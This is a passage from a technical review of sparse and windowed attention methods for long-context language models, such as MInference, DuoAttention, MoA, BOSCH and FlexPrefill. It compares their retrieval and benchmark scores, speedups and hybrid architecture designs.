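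The passkey was about 14,400 tokens from the end, slightly more than six window lengths. At the last block of the last layer, where the answer has to be, training raised the classifier's accuracy from 56% to 100% for PowerAttention but lowered it from 48% to 37% for the plain window.

So models do relay information through layers, but with a window they can do so only a few times before the signal is lost. These tests all used a single item. For longer lists of similar items, the closest test from Chen and colleagues is on RULER, a synthetic benchmark of 13 tasks. Its retrieval tasks range from finding one item in filler text to finding one among many similar items. In this test, the models kept full attention in two of every seven layers, so they could reach every position whatever pattern the other layers used. At 32,000 tokens, full attention scored 91.4 on the retrieval tasks, but PowerAttention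 scored 62.9 and the plain window 44.9, so being able to reach a token is evidently not enough to retrieve it reliably.

### MInference's comparison

Jiang and colleagues, who provide the most direct evidence on key-value retrieval, first measured how much the important positions change from one prompt to another. In a prompt of 128,000 tokens, they kept the 4,000 columns of LLaMA-3-8B's attention matrix with the most weight, where each column holds the attention one token receives from all later queries. These 4,000 tokens, about 3% of the prompt, received 96.8% of the attention weight. When they kept the same positions for a different prompt, the share fell to 83.7%, so about five times as much weight was missed.

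Attention sinks could account for much of the 83.7% recall. Recall over a whole prompt is also a very poor measure of retrieval, because the question involves perhaps 50 of the 128,000 queries. If each of those 50 had half its attention weight on the right pair and lost all of it, recall would fall by only 0.02 percentage points.

The important positions even change within a single answer. In *RetrievalAttention*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-3-8B a key-value prompt of 100,000 tokens and recorded which 1,000 tokens received the most attention weight at each step of the answer. These tokens held 89% of the weight on average. When the first step's 1,000 tokens were reused for the later steps, their share fell to 71%.

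Jiang and colleagues then used InfiniteBench to compare full attention during prefill with three sparse alternatives. The StreamingLLM pattern kept the first 1,000 tokens and a window of 4,000. MInference, their own method, works out for each prompt which positions most heads should attend to. A static version of MInference used the same positions for every prompt. The table gives the scores for the three retrieval tests and for summarizing a novel, except those for the static version on GLM-4-9B, which they did not report.

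| Model | Prefill | Key-value | Passkey | Number | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Full attention | 14.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.2 |
| | StreamingLLM | 0.8 | 86.8 | 5.1 | 21.0 |
| | MInference, static | 0.2 | 92.4 | 96.3 | 19.9 |
| | MInference | 12.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.5 |
| Yi-9B | Full attention | 28.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 8.2 |
| | StreamingLLM | 1.6 | 39.2 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| | MInference, static | 1.0 | 60.9 | 38.5 | 5.8 |
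| | MInference | 27.6 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 7.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | Full attention | 41.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 28.3 |
| | StreamingLLM | 0.6 | 97.1 | 25.6 | 27.7 |
| | MInference | 43.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 28.8 |

Both fixed methods lost nearly all of the key-value answers, while MInference kept nearly all of them. The two versions of MInference give the most informative comparison because they use the same kinds of pattern but differ in whether the positions depend on the prompt. On LLaMA-3-8B, the static version found more than 90% of passkeys and numbers but only 0.2% of the values. StreamingLLM also failed on the larger LLaMA-3-70B, scoring 0.0 on key-value retrieval, compared with 34.0 for full attention and 39.0 for MInference.

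With StreamingLLM, LLaMA-3-8B answered 4 of 500 questions correctly (0.8%), about what one would expect if it could answer only when the relevant pair was in view. The last query can attend to 4.1% of the list, and the model answers 14.4% of the questions correctly with full attention, so the expected score is 3 correct answers if the questions cover the list evenly. The same calculation gives 6 for Yi-9B, which got 8, and 8 for GLM-4-9B, which got 3. These results show no sign that information from distant pairs passed through the layers to the end of the prompt.

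The methods gave different kinds of wrong answers. In one example, StreamingLLM returned the wrong identifier in exactly the right format, an error a user could easily overlook. The static version of MInference repeated a meaningless scrap of code.

### Summaries and other weak points

Summary scores hardly changed on LLaMA-3-8B and GLM-4-9B, but on Yi-9B they fell by about a third, from an already very low score. The results on the first two models fit the idea that a fixed pattern does less harm when the relevant information is spread throughout the text. A novel mentions its main characters many times, so a model that loses one passage can often find similar information in another.

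But the summary score is a poor measure of what the model understood, because it counts how much of the wording matches a reference summary. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the StreamingLLM summary is fluent but has serious factual errors, including a boat trip that isn't in the novel. For the same novel, the static version of MInference produced only repeated nonsense, although its average score across novels was 19.9, compared with 20.2 for full attention. The damage was visible on multiple-choice questions about novels, which have definite answers. LLaMA-3-8B scored 67.3 on them with full attention and 40.2 with StreamingLLM.

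The key-value scores are also limited because full attention itself failed on most questions. It answered only 72 correctly with LLaMA-3-8B, 144 with Yi-9B and 205 with GLM-4-9B. Those counts are large enough to show a collapse to almost zero. MInference scored slightly below full attention on LLaMA-3-8B and slightly above it on GLM-4-9B, but differences of 8 or 10 answers in 500 could easily be chance.

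The passkey and number results are harder to explain. The two tests are nearly the same, but with StreamingLLM, LLaMA-3-8B found 86.8% of the passkeys and only 5.1% of the numbers. A score of 5.1% corresponds to 3 of the 59 positions, roughly the part of the text in view. A dilated version of the pattern had the opposite result on the same model, with 5.0% of the passkeys and 87.5% of the numbers. If the model relayed the passkeys, which take two tokens, but failed to relay the numbers, which take four, that would explain the first result but not the second. Two swapped figures in the table could explain both, but that is a guess. It seems best not to draw conclusions about relaying from these two columns.

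All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may be better at key-value retrieval with full attention, so a fixed pattern could lower their scores by more. A larger drop was already possible in Li and colleagues' tests, where LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 57.1 on exact-retrieval tasks with full attention.

### Where the loss arises

In the MInference comparison, every method was sparse only during prefill. The cache still held the keys and values of the whole prompt, and during decoding each new query could read all of them. Retrieval failed although the model had deleted nothing. (Deletion causes the same failure. Liu and colleagues treated prefill as already complete and applied the StreamingLLM pattern only while generating the answer. LLaMA-3-8B then scored 1.0 on key-value retrieval, compared with 17.5 for full attention.)

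Timing explains some of this. The model computes the first token of its answer from the last token of the prompt, which is still part of prefill and can attend only to the window and the first tokens. If the answer starts with the wrong identifier, full access to the cache afterwards comes too late. If this explanation is right, it should be enough to let the last part of the prompt, which contains the question, attend to everything. Doing this for the last 128 tokens of a 128,000-token prompt would take only about 0.2% of the comparisons in full attention.

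Li and colleagues tested this pattern, which they call Tri-shape, against A-shape, the same pattern without the extra access. Both used full attention during decoding. The scores below are averages over three exact-retrieval tasks: key-value retrieval, finding a string by its beginning and end, and tracing chains of variables.

| Model | Full attention | A-shape | Tri-shape | MInference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
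| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 57.1 | 14.0 | 18.1 | 39.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 48.9 | 27.2 | 31.5 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.5 | 24.0 | 25.7 | 45.6 |

Tri-shape recovered between 6% and 20% of the lost points, which is less than expected if the only problem was that the question's tokens could not attend to the key-value pair. MInference also lost up to 18 points on these tasks, despite its near-perfect results on InfiniteBench.

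The averages probably understate Tri-shape's effect, because each conversation had about five questions and Li and colleagues report that Tri-shape helped mainly with the first. A-shape improved in later rounds, perhaps because the researchers had inserted the correct answers to earlier questions into the conversation. They also think that Tri-shape helps the model follow instructions, since A-shape often led to random output. If so, some of Tri-shape's gain is unrelated to finding the key-value pair.

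*TriangleMix* (He, Zhang et al., 2025) provides a cleaner test because it also varies the layers. It divides the attention matrix into three parts: the first tokens and the window, the distant tokens that the last 128 prompt tokens attend to, and the distant tokens that all other prompt tokens attend to. The next table shows the results of removing different parts from LLaMA-3.1-8B. "Window" means the first 8 tokens and a window of 512, and "triangle" means the same pattern plus full access for the last 128 tokens. In passage retrieval, a task from another benchmark, the model must identify which passage a description belongs to.

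| Layers 1–16 | Layers 17–32 | RULER at 128,000 tokens | Passage retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 78.1 | 99.7 |
| Window | Window | 3.3 | 11.8 |
| Triangle | Triangle | 39.0 | 42.0 |
| Full | Window | 71.9 | 98.3 |
| Full | Triangle | 77.5 | 98.3 |

Giving the last tokens full access raised the RULER score from 3.3 to 39.0, so about half of the loss came from the question's tokens being unable to attend to distant text. Letting the other prompt tokens also attend to distant text in the first 16 layers recovered nearly all of the rest, raising the score to 77.5. The same access in the last 16 layers made a difference of only 0.6 points. TriangleMix, the combination in the bottom row, cuts the time to the first token by 32% at this length.

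RULER covers more than retrieval, but He and colleagues also examined key-value retrieval separately, using lists of about 2,000 tokens. They calculated how much a small proportional change in each attention weight would affect the score of the correct first answer token. The score was much more sensitive to the last tokens' attention to distant tokens than to the other tokens' distant attention, although the average weights were similarly low in both cases. For the other tokens, sensitivity was moderate in the lower layers and dropped sharply between layers 10 and 20. The direct tests in the table also point to the lower layers, and they are stronger evidence because this method adds up positive and negative effects, which can cancel out.

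Tokens in the middle of a prompt plausibly need distant text even before the model reaches the question, because the lower layers prepare the vectors from which the higher layers compute keys and values. If a fixed pattern blocks that text and the vectors change, a pair can still be in the cache and fully readable, but its key no longer matches the query as it did in training. This is an inference, but it would also explain why full access during decoding did not restore retrieval in the MInference comparison.

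He and colleagues suggest that in the higher layers, the distant attention of middle tokens mostly helps predict the next token of the prompt. The model needs those predictions in training, but not when the user has already written the prompt. They checked this on 100 Wikipedia articles of 2,048 tokens by letting tokens 512 to 1,024 attend only to the window and the first tokens in the last 16 layers. Perplexity rose from 8.02 to 8.34 for the 128 tokens right after these, but only from 7.79 to 7.81 for the last 128 tokens of the article.

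## Is it enough to keep full attention in some heads or layers?

In the TriangleMix experiment, LLaMA-3.1-8B lost only 0.6 points on RULER when most of the distant attention was removed from the upper half of its layers. This suggests that a model can keep full attention in the parts that do retrieval and use windowed attention everywhere else. Those parts can be whole layers or individual heads. Developers can apply this split to a finished model or train a model with it from the start.

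### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that copy information from distant text. They hid a sentence, the needle, in unrelated text and asked the model about it. At each step of the answer they recorded which token each head attended to most. A head earned credit for a needle token if that token received its largest weight and was also the token the model was writing. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle it copied in this way:

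$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|},$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copied. A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. The researchers averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called any head above 0.1 a retrieval head.

In models from four families, only 3% to 6% of heads passed that threshold, and 45% to 73% never copied a needle token. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so a few dozen would pass. Twelve of its heads were active in every context.

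Wu and colleagues then switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, and every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100. Switching off 50 random heads lowered scores much less. When only the strongest heads were off, models tended to recover part of the needle, and when more were off, they made up an answer. In one case the needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, and the model's answer was to go to the beach. When models made up answers, their retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token, the attention sink.

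This shows that retrieval fails without these heads, but the other 95% may also need distant text. A head that never copies a needle token may still help prepare the keys that retrieval heads match against, as the TriangleMix results suggest for the lower layers. To find out how many heads need the whole text, researchers have to restrict how much of it the others can attend to and test what the model can no longer do.

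### DuoAttention

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, took this approach (Guangxuan Xiao also led the work on StreamingLLM). They define a retrieval head by its effect, as one that significantly changes the model's output when it can attend only to the first tokens and a recent window. Their method finds such heads in three steps:

1. Each key-value head gets a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which starts at 1. The head computes both kinds of attention and outputs $\alpha \cdot \text{full} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{window}$. LLaMA-3-8B needs 256 gates.
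2. The model reads a long text with ten random 32-word passkeys in it and has to repeat them at the end. Training adjusts only the gates. The loss is the squared difference between the model's final vectors for those passkeys and the ones it produces with full attention, plus 0.05 times the sum of the gates. The second term pushes every gate towards 0, so a gate stays high only if lowering it would disturb the recall of the passkeys.
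3. After 2,000 training steps, a threshold splits the heads. Those above it keep full attention. Those below it keep only the first tokens and a window, 64 and 256 tokens in the long-context tests.

Training on synthetic passkeys matters because the gates learn little from ordinary text, for the same reason that perplexity hides retrieval failures. The model retrieved passkeys much less reliably when Xiao and colleagues trained the gates on ordinary text or picked heads by their attention weights.

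The threshold was set so that a quarter of the heads kept full attention in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, and half did in a long-context version of Llama-3-8B. LongBench is a set of 21 tasks that includes question answering, summaries and code. StreamingLLM had the same cache budget in this comparison.

| | Llama-2-7B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with full attention | 25% | 50% |
| Memory reduction, up to | 2.55× | 1.67× |
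| Decoding speedup, up to | 2.18× | 1.50× |
| Prefill speedup, up to | 1.73× | 1.63× |
| LongBench, full attention | 37.5 | 40.1 |
| LongBench, DuoAttention | 34.5 | 40.2 |
| LongBench, StreamingLLM | 27.8 | 32.3 |

LLaMA-3-8B's average score stayed the same, while Llama-2-7B's fell by 3 points. On needle tests, both models did about as well as with full attention, and LLaMA-3-8B did so at lengths up to about a million tokens.

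A quarter or a half is much more than the 5% of heads that copy needles. Grouped-query attention explains some of the gap for LLaMA-3-8B, because a shared set of keys and values must be kept if any of its four query heads needs it. If 5% of query heads were retrieval heads and they were scattered at random, about 19% of the groups would contain at least one. The rest of the gap may come from heads that help retrieval without copying anything.

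The needle tests also resemble the training task, since both use an unusual string hidden in ordinary text. They are weak evidence of how well a model retrieves from long lists of similar pairs.

### Windows of different lengths

DuoAttention gives a head either the whole text or a few hundred tokens. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MoA*, allow lengths in between. Their method, Mixture of Attention Spans, lets head $h$ attend to

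$$S_h=\alpha_h+\beta_h N$$

tokens of an input of length $N$. A head with $\beta_h=0$ has an ordinary fixed window, while the window of a head with a larger $\beta_h$ grows with the text. To choose the values, Fu and colleagues use gradients to estimate how much the model's loss would rise if each attention weight were set to zero. They add up these estimates for every candidate window, and an optimizer picks the combination with the smallest total loss for a given average length.

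The test was key-value retrieval, with 100 questions at each length. On LLaMA-3-8B with 16,000 tokens, full attention retrieved 97% of the values. StreamingLLM, with a span of half the text in every head, retrieved 52%, about what one would expect if the model can answer only when the pair is within that span. Mixture of Attention Spans retrieved 100% with the same average span. At 256,000 tokens, full attention retrieved 37%, StreamingLLM 25% and Mixture of Attention Spans 46%.

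A smaller budget shows more clearly where the gain comes from. With an average span of a quarter of the text, Vicuna-7B, an older model based on Llama 2, had these retrieval scores:

| What may vary | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same span everywhere) | 25% | 15% |
| Span per layer | 31% | 26% |
| Span per head | 95% | 41% |
| Span per head, with its own growth rate | 98% | 43% |
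| Full attention | 98% | 62% |

At 8,000 tokens, varying the attention span between layers hardly helped, but varying it between heads recovered nearly all of the loss. At 16,000 tokens, a gap of 19 points remained. These lists are also much easier than those in InfiniteBench, where LLaMA-3-8B missed most of the values even with full attention.

When attending to half the text on average, the method generated 1.7 to 1.9 times as many tokens per second as vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Fu and colleagues report a speedup of 6.6 to 8.2 times over a simpler FlashAttention setup. They attribute a factor of about 3 in that speedup to keeping the cache at a fixed size during generation, and only about 1.5 to computing less attention.

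Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOSCH* that ranking the heads once and then converting the lowest-ranked ones has a weakness, because some heads can become more important after others lose their distant attention. BOSCH therefore repeatedly converts a set of heads to a 1,024-token window, measures how many needles the model still finds in 64 texts of 32,000 tokens, and adjusts the set. To keep the search manageable, it first estimates how much conversion each layer tolerates, then searches small groups of layers together. The heads it chose depended on how many it had to convert. On Qwen3-8B, 26% of the heads it chose when converting a quarter of the model's heads were no longer in the set when it converted half.

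The next table gives needle scores for Qwen3-8B at up to 32,000 tokens, without retraining. The original model scored 99.1. "Whole layers" means converting layers at regular intervals. The Fisher method ranks heads once, by how much of their useful attention already falls inside the window.

| Share converted | 25% | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 72.9 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 12.6 |
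| Heads, Fisher ranking | 94.2 | 89.3 | 63.4 | 29.0 |
| Heads, BOSCH | 98.9 | 90.3 | 72.7 | 42.5 |

Most of the benefit comes from choosing heads instead of layers, and the search adds a smaller amount. But needle scores overstate how well the converted model handles long contexts. With half of the heads converted, BOSCH's score on a version of LongBench fell from 57.1 to 41.8, whereas DuoAttention had no average loss at the same ratio. Some of this gap may be due to differences between the models tested, and to DuoAttention keeping the first tokens as well as a window, while BOSCH keeps only the window.

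Converting heads to sparse attention hurts retrieval more when the model has to find the right needle among similar ones. In a test with 64,000 tokens and 75% of heads converted, the score on that task fell from 44.7 to 13.9, while the score for finding a single needle fell from 49.3 to 41.3.

Retraining recovers much of the lost performance. After another 2.5 billion tokens of training with 75% of heads converted, the head-level versions nearly matched full attention on needle-in-a-haystack tests and came closer to it on LongBench. The versions with whole layers converted were still clearly behind.

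### Training with window layers from the start

Keeping full attention only in certain whole layers works badly on a finished model, but several developers build models that way from the start. Google's Gemma 3 (2025) limits attention to a window of 1,024 tokens in five of every six layers and uses full attention in the sixth. Gemma 4 (2026) also mixes the two kinds of layer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models alternate full-attention layers with layers that have a 128-token window. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that combines the 128-token window of gpt-oss with the 5:1 ratio of Gemma 3. The model has 309 billion parameters and 48 layers, of which 39 use the window and 9 use full attention.

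For each token, a key-value head in MiMo-V2-Flash stores 192 numbers for the key and 128 for the value. The 9 full-attention layers have 4 such heads each, so at 16 bits per number they take 9 × 4 × 320 × 2 = 23,040 bytes per token, or 5.6 GiB for a text of 262,144 tokens. The 39 window layers have 8 heads each but keep only 128 tokens, which takes 24 MiB however long the text is. If all 48 layers were like the full ones, the cache would take 30 GiB, 5.3 times as much. A smaller window would save little memory, because the full layers account for nearly all of the model's cache, and their share grows with the length of the text.

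Before settling on this design, Xiaomi compared it with full attention on a 32-billion-parameter model. It trained every version the same way, on 250 billion tokens at a length of 8,192 and 40 billion more at 32,768, followed by fine-tuning. MMLU is a general-knowledge exam. In NoLiMa, the question and the needle share hardly any words, and in MRCR, the model has to find one of several similar passages in a long conversation.

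| Attention | MMLU | RULER, 32K | NoLiMa | MRCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full in all layers | 57.3 | 89.4 | 49.7 | 32.5 |
| Hybrid, window 128 | 58.3 | 89.4 | 51.2 | 34.4 |
| Hybrid, window 512 | 58.3 | 84.7 | 38.5 | 19.6 |

The hybrid with the 128-token window did at least as well as full attention on all four tests. Both hybrids have a learned term in the softmax denominator that takes the place of an attention sink. Without this term, the 128-token hybrid scored only 54.9 on MMLU.

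Surprisingly, the larger window did much worse at retrieval. Xiaomi guesses that a small window forces the layers to specialize, with the window layers handling nearby text and the full layers handling everything distant. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, found evidence for this in much smaller models, with at most 0.66 billion parameters. They trained hybrids that alternate full layers with either window layers or recurrent layers, which compress the past into a state of fixed size. After training, they limited one kind of layer at a time to about 2,048 tokens. Limiting the full layers made the model much worse at predicting tokens that depend on distant text, while limiting the others made little difference.

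Retrieval heads also formed later in the model with a 2,048-token window than in those with smaller windows. Qiao and colleagues call this "Large-Window Laziness". A window of that size already covers most of what helps to predict the next token, so the full layers get little training signal to look farther back. With enough training the difference shrank, and all the hybrids approached the level of full attention. Xiaomi's comparison used only about 9 training tokens per parameter, whereas Qiao and colleagues used at least 100, so Xiaomi's 512-token version might have caught up with longer training.

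The placement of the full-attention layers matters too. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) reports that 1-billion-parameter models performed best when these layers were spread through the middle of the stack, and worse when all of them were at the beginning or the end.

### Why MiniMax kept full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax tried combining window and full attention in its 229.9-billion-parameter M2 model, but decided to keep full attention in all 62 layers. According to its technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), MiniMax converted the model to hybrid attention and continued pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. It tried several ratios of window to full attention, mixed the two kinds between layers and within layers, changed the position encoding and added sink tokens. MiniMax doesn't give the ratios or the window sizes, so the result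 is hard to compare with other designs.

The next table shows scores after pretraining. In RULER's word-extraction task, the model identifies the most common words in a long list. In the translation test, it translates Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, using reference material in the prompt.

| Test | Full attention | Window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
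| RULER retrieval, 32K | 99 | 99 |
| RULER retrieval, 128K | 99 | 93 |
| RULER word extraction, 32K | 99 | 99 |
| RULER word extraction, 128K | 90 | 72 |
| Kalamang to English | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| English to Kalamang | 44.8 | 27.2 |

RULER scores show no difference up to 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens the hybrid lost 6 points on retrieval and 18 on word extraction. The second loss suggests that the problem goes beyond finding single facts, because counting words requires gathering information from the whole list.

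Results after fine-tuning were more mixed. The hybrid's score fell from 54.7 to 50.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and from 32.5 to 21.0 on a simulated telecom help desk. It rose from 62.3 to 67.5 on a similar test set in a shop. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so the 4.5-point drop could be due to chance. MiniMax judged that, overall, the hybrids did significantly worse on tasks longer than 32,000 tokens and about equally well on shorter ones.

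MiniMax had reason to distrust good scores on standard benchmarks. Its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a recurrent method. *MiniMax-01* (2025) also describes small tests of window layers with full attention every eight layers. Sun, who led M2's pretraining, writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the Lightning Attention hybrid looked just as good as full attention on MMLU, MATH, LongBench and another common reasoning test, but was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning at a larger scale. The team then developed measures of this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but could not tell whether those measures would still hold for bigger models.

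That episode concerned Lightning Attention, but the table for the window hybrids has the same pattern. Anyone who had tested only MMLU, MATH and RULER at 32,000 tokens would have concluded that the hybrid was free of cost. (MiniMax has since turned to a learned form of sparse attention for its M3 model.)

### Does conversion explain the difference?

Sun attributes the failure to when the window layers are introduced. Retrieval heads and induction heads form early in pretraining, and further training can hardly move them to other layers. If a developer then converts a full-attention layer into a window layer, its retrieval heads lose access to distant text, and few other heads take over retrieval. A model that has window layers from the start would instead form its retrieval heads in the full-attention layers.

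Much of the evidence fits this. Wu and colleagues found that models keep nearly the same retrieval heads through later training. Retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and versions derived from it, but below 0.1 between model families. In BOSCH, converting whole layers destroyed retrieval, while choosing heads carefully preserved much of it. Chen and colleagues' Qwen2-7B, which lost about half of its RULER retrieval score with a window in most layers, was also a converted model. Among the hybrids trained from scratch, Xiaomi's version with the 128-token window matched or surpassed full attention, and those of Qiao and colleagues approached it with enough training. Xiaomi's 512-token version is an exception, since it fell far behind on NoLiMa and MRCR even though it was not converted.

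Sun also says that the important heads could keep full attention, but that finding them all by hand is nearly impossible. DuoAttention and BOSCH find them automatically, at least well enough for needle tests. MiniMax tried mixing attention types within layers, but its results don't show how well a search like BOSCH's would have done on M2.

The weak point in this explanation is that the comparisons with full attention by Xiaomi and by Qiao and colleagues stopped at 32,000 tokens. At that length, MiniMax's converted model also matched full attention on RULER. MiMo-V2-Flash finds almost every needle at up to 256,000 tokens, but Xiaomi did not train a full-attention version for comparison at that scale. A hybrid trained from scratch could therefore still have the deficit that MiniMax saw at 128,000 tokens, particularly on tasks such as word extraction. Settling this would require testing three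 versions of one model well beyond 32,000 tokens: one with full attention, one with window layers from the start, and one with window layers added later.

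## How can a model choose what to attend to while reading the prompt?

A model that keeps full attention in some heads or layers still compares every pair of tokens there, and its other heads or layers can't attend to distant text. Input-dependent selection lets any head attend to distant tokens, but only to those that seem to matter in the current prompt. Finding those tokens by computing every dot product would take half of attention's arithmetic, so a method that did this could be at most twice as fast as full attention.

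Prefill methods therefore have to choose what to attend to based on far fewer scores, and many queries have to share each choice so that the GPU can reuse the keys it fetches. These methods select columns, diagonals and blocks of the attention matrix. A column is one key that all later queries attend to. A diagonal contains all pairs of tokens at the same distance, such as every token with the one 100 positions before it. A block pairs a run of neighbouring queries with a run of neighbouring keys.

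### MInference's offline search

MInference, which retained most of the correct key-value answers lost with fixed positions, gives each head one of three patterns. An A-shape head uses the StreamingLLM pattern. A vertical-slash head attends to columns and diagonals of the attention matrix that change with the prompt. A block-sparse head attends to selected blocks, which suits heads whose attention is scattered but clustered. Jiang and colleagues found that a significant weight is generally only about 5 positions from its nearest significant neighbour.

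A search assigns a pattern to each head once per model, before anyone uses the model. It tries six candidates for each head: an A-shape with the first 1,024 tokens and a window of 4,096, four vertical-slash patterns ranging from 30 columns with 2,048 diagonals to 3,000 columns with 200 diagonals, and a block-sparse pattern with 100 blocks. The search adjusts the candidates until they need about the same amount of compute on a real GPU, then picks the one whose output is closest to full attention's. This takes about 15 minutes on one A100, and more than 90% of heads get a vertical-slash pattern.

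The search uses a single example, a key-value retrieval prompt of 30,000 tokens. Jiang and colleagues report that the resulting settings work well for other lengths and subjects. But the example is from the same kind of task as the key-value test, which may have helped MInference on that test.

### Selecting columns and diagonals

The search fixes how many columns, diagonals or blocks a head gets. For each new prompt, a vertical-slash head then works out which ones:

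1. It computes the attention weights of the last 64 queries over all keys.
2. It adds up these weights along each column and keeps the columns with the highest totals.
3. It does the same along each diagonal.
4. It extends the chosen columns and diagonals to the whole matrix and computes attention only there.

A prompt of eight tokens with two probe queries instead of 64 shows how this works. The last two queries have these weights:

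| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 | Key 5 | Key 6 | Key 7 | Key 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 7 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | |
| Query 8 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

If the head can keep two columns and one diagonal, it keeps columns 1 and 4 and the diagonal at distance 2. That diagonal pairs query 7 with key 5 and query 8 with key 6, and its total of 0.50 is the highest (the next best have 0.33). Query 7 can now attend to keys 1, 4 and 5, and query 8 to keys 1, 4 and 6, with a recall of 0.80 each. The other queries follow the same pattern, so query 5 can attend to keys 1, 3 and 4. It can't attend to key 2, even if it needs to, because the probes gave that key too little attention.

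This mask contains 17 of the 36 possible pairs, and the probes took another 15 comparisons, so the method saves almost nothing on eight tokens. On a long prompt of $n$ tokens, 64 probes need about $64n$ comparisons, whereas full attention needs about $n^2/2$. The ratio is $128/n$, or 0.1% at 128,000 tokens. Since the probes need the weights but not the values, they take about 0.05% of the arithmetic of full attention.

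A block-sparse head averages the queries and the keys in blocks of 64 instead of using probes. It then computes attention weights between the averages and keeps the highest-scoring blocks. The dot product of two averages equals the average of all 4,096 dot products in the block, so one dot product gives a rough estimate for the whole block, although averaging can hide one important token.

### How well MInference works

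To see how much each pattern contributes, Jiang and colleagues gave every head of LLaMA-3-8B the same pattern and repeated the InfiniteBench tests:

| Patterns | Key-value retrieval | Passkey | Average of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 12.8 | 100.0 | 38.8 |
| Vertical-slash only | 5.0 | 100.0 | 37.1 |
| Block-sparse only | 0.0 | 59.5 | 18.7 |

When every head used the vertical-slash pattern, the average score hardly changed, but the number of correct key-value answers fell from 64 to 25 out of 500. In the full method, fewer than a tenth of the heads used another pattern, so a few heads account for most of the correct answers. Diagonals also matter more than one might expect for finding a pair at an arbitrary position. With many columns but only one diagonal, the key-value score was 0.0, and with many diagonals but only one column, it was 4.2. One diagonal is probably too few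 because a window of recent tokens consists of neighbouring diagonals, so a head with only one loses most of the nearby text.

On RULER at 128,000 tokens, MInference did better than full attention on two models and worse on the third:

| Model | Full attention | StreamingLLM | MInference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 72.2 | 9.4 | 77.6 |
| Yi-9B | 62.9 | 12.8 | 56.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 80.8 | 39.1 | 84.0 |

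On a single A100, MInference sped up prefill by a factor of 1.8 at 100,000 tokens, 4.1 at 300,000, 6.8 at 500,000 and 10 at 1 million, where the wait fell from 30 minutes to 3. Selection took 5% to 20% of the time, much more than the operation count suggests. At 1 million tokens, the vertical-slash program ran 13 times as fast as FlashAttention and spent 5% to 15% of its time on selection. That is 0.4% to 1.2% of the time full attention takes, although the probes need only about 0.006% of full attention's arithmetic. The rest of the selection time goes into work such as adding up the weights, sorting them and building the list of positions for the GPU. At 10,000 tokens, selection takes 30% of the time and MInference is hardly faster than full attention.

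The accuracy results did not hold for the next version of the model. Three other groups tested MInference on LLaMA-3.1-8B at 128,000 tokens, and all found a large loss on RULER. The score fell from 78.1 to 58.2 in *FlexPrefill* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from 76.9 to 54.1 in *XAttention* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), and from 76.3 to 67.0 in *SeerAttention* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). All three papers propose competing methods, but *XAttention* and *SeerAttention* report using MInference's official settings.

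### A coverage target instead of a fixed budget

MInference gives a head the same number of columns and diagonals for every prompt. FlexPrefill instead sets a target for attention recall, usually 90% or 95%, and adds columns, diagonals or blocks until their estimated share of the attention weight reaches it. It therefore selects more tokens for a head whose attention is scattered than for one whose attention is concentrated.

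Lai and colleagues justify the target with a limit on the error. If the selected tokens $S$ have a recall of $a_S$, then

$$|\text{full output}-\text{sparse output}|\le(1-a_S)\sum_j|v_j| ,$$

where $v_j$ is the value of token $j$. With 128,000 tokens the sum is so large that the limit is of little practical use, but it does show why higher recall should bring the output closer to that of full attention.

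FlexPrefill also chooses each head's pattern while processing the prompt, so it needs no offline search. It computes how the last 128 queries distribute their attention over blocks of keys, once exactly and once from averaged queries and keys. If the two results are close, it uses the averages to select blocks for all queries. Otherwise, it uses the attention of the last 128 queries to select columns and diagonals.

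The coverage target seems to matter much more than this switching. When Lai and colleagues turned the switching off, so that every head of LLaMA-3.1-8B used columns and diagonals, the model's RULER score at 128,000 tokens fell only from 79.1 to 78.6. MInference, which uses a fixed budget, scored 58.2. The two methods also differ in other ways, such as the number of probes, but columns and diagonals can evidently work on this model if there are enough of them.

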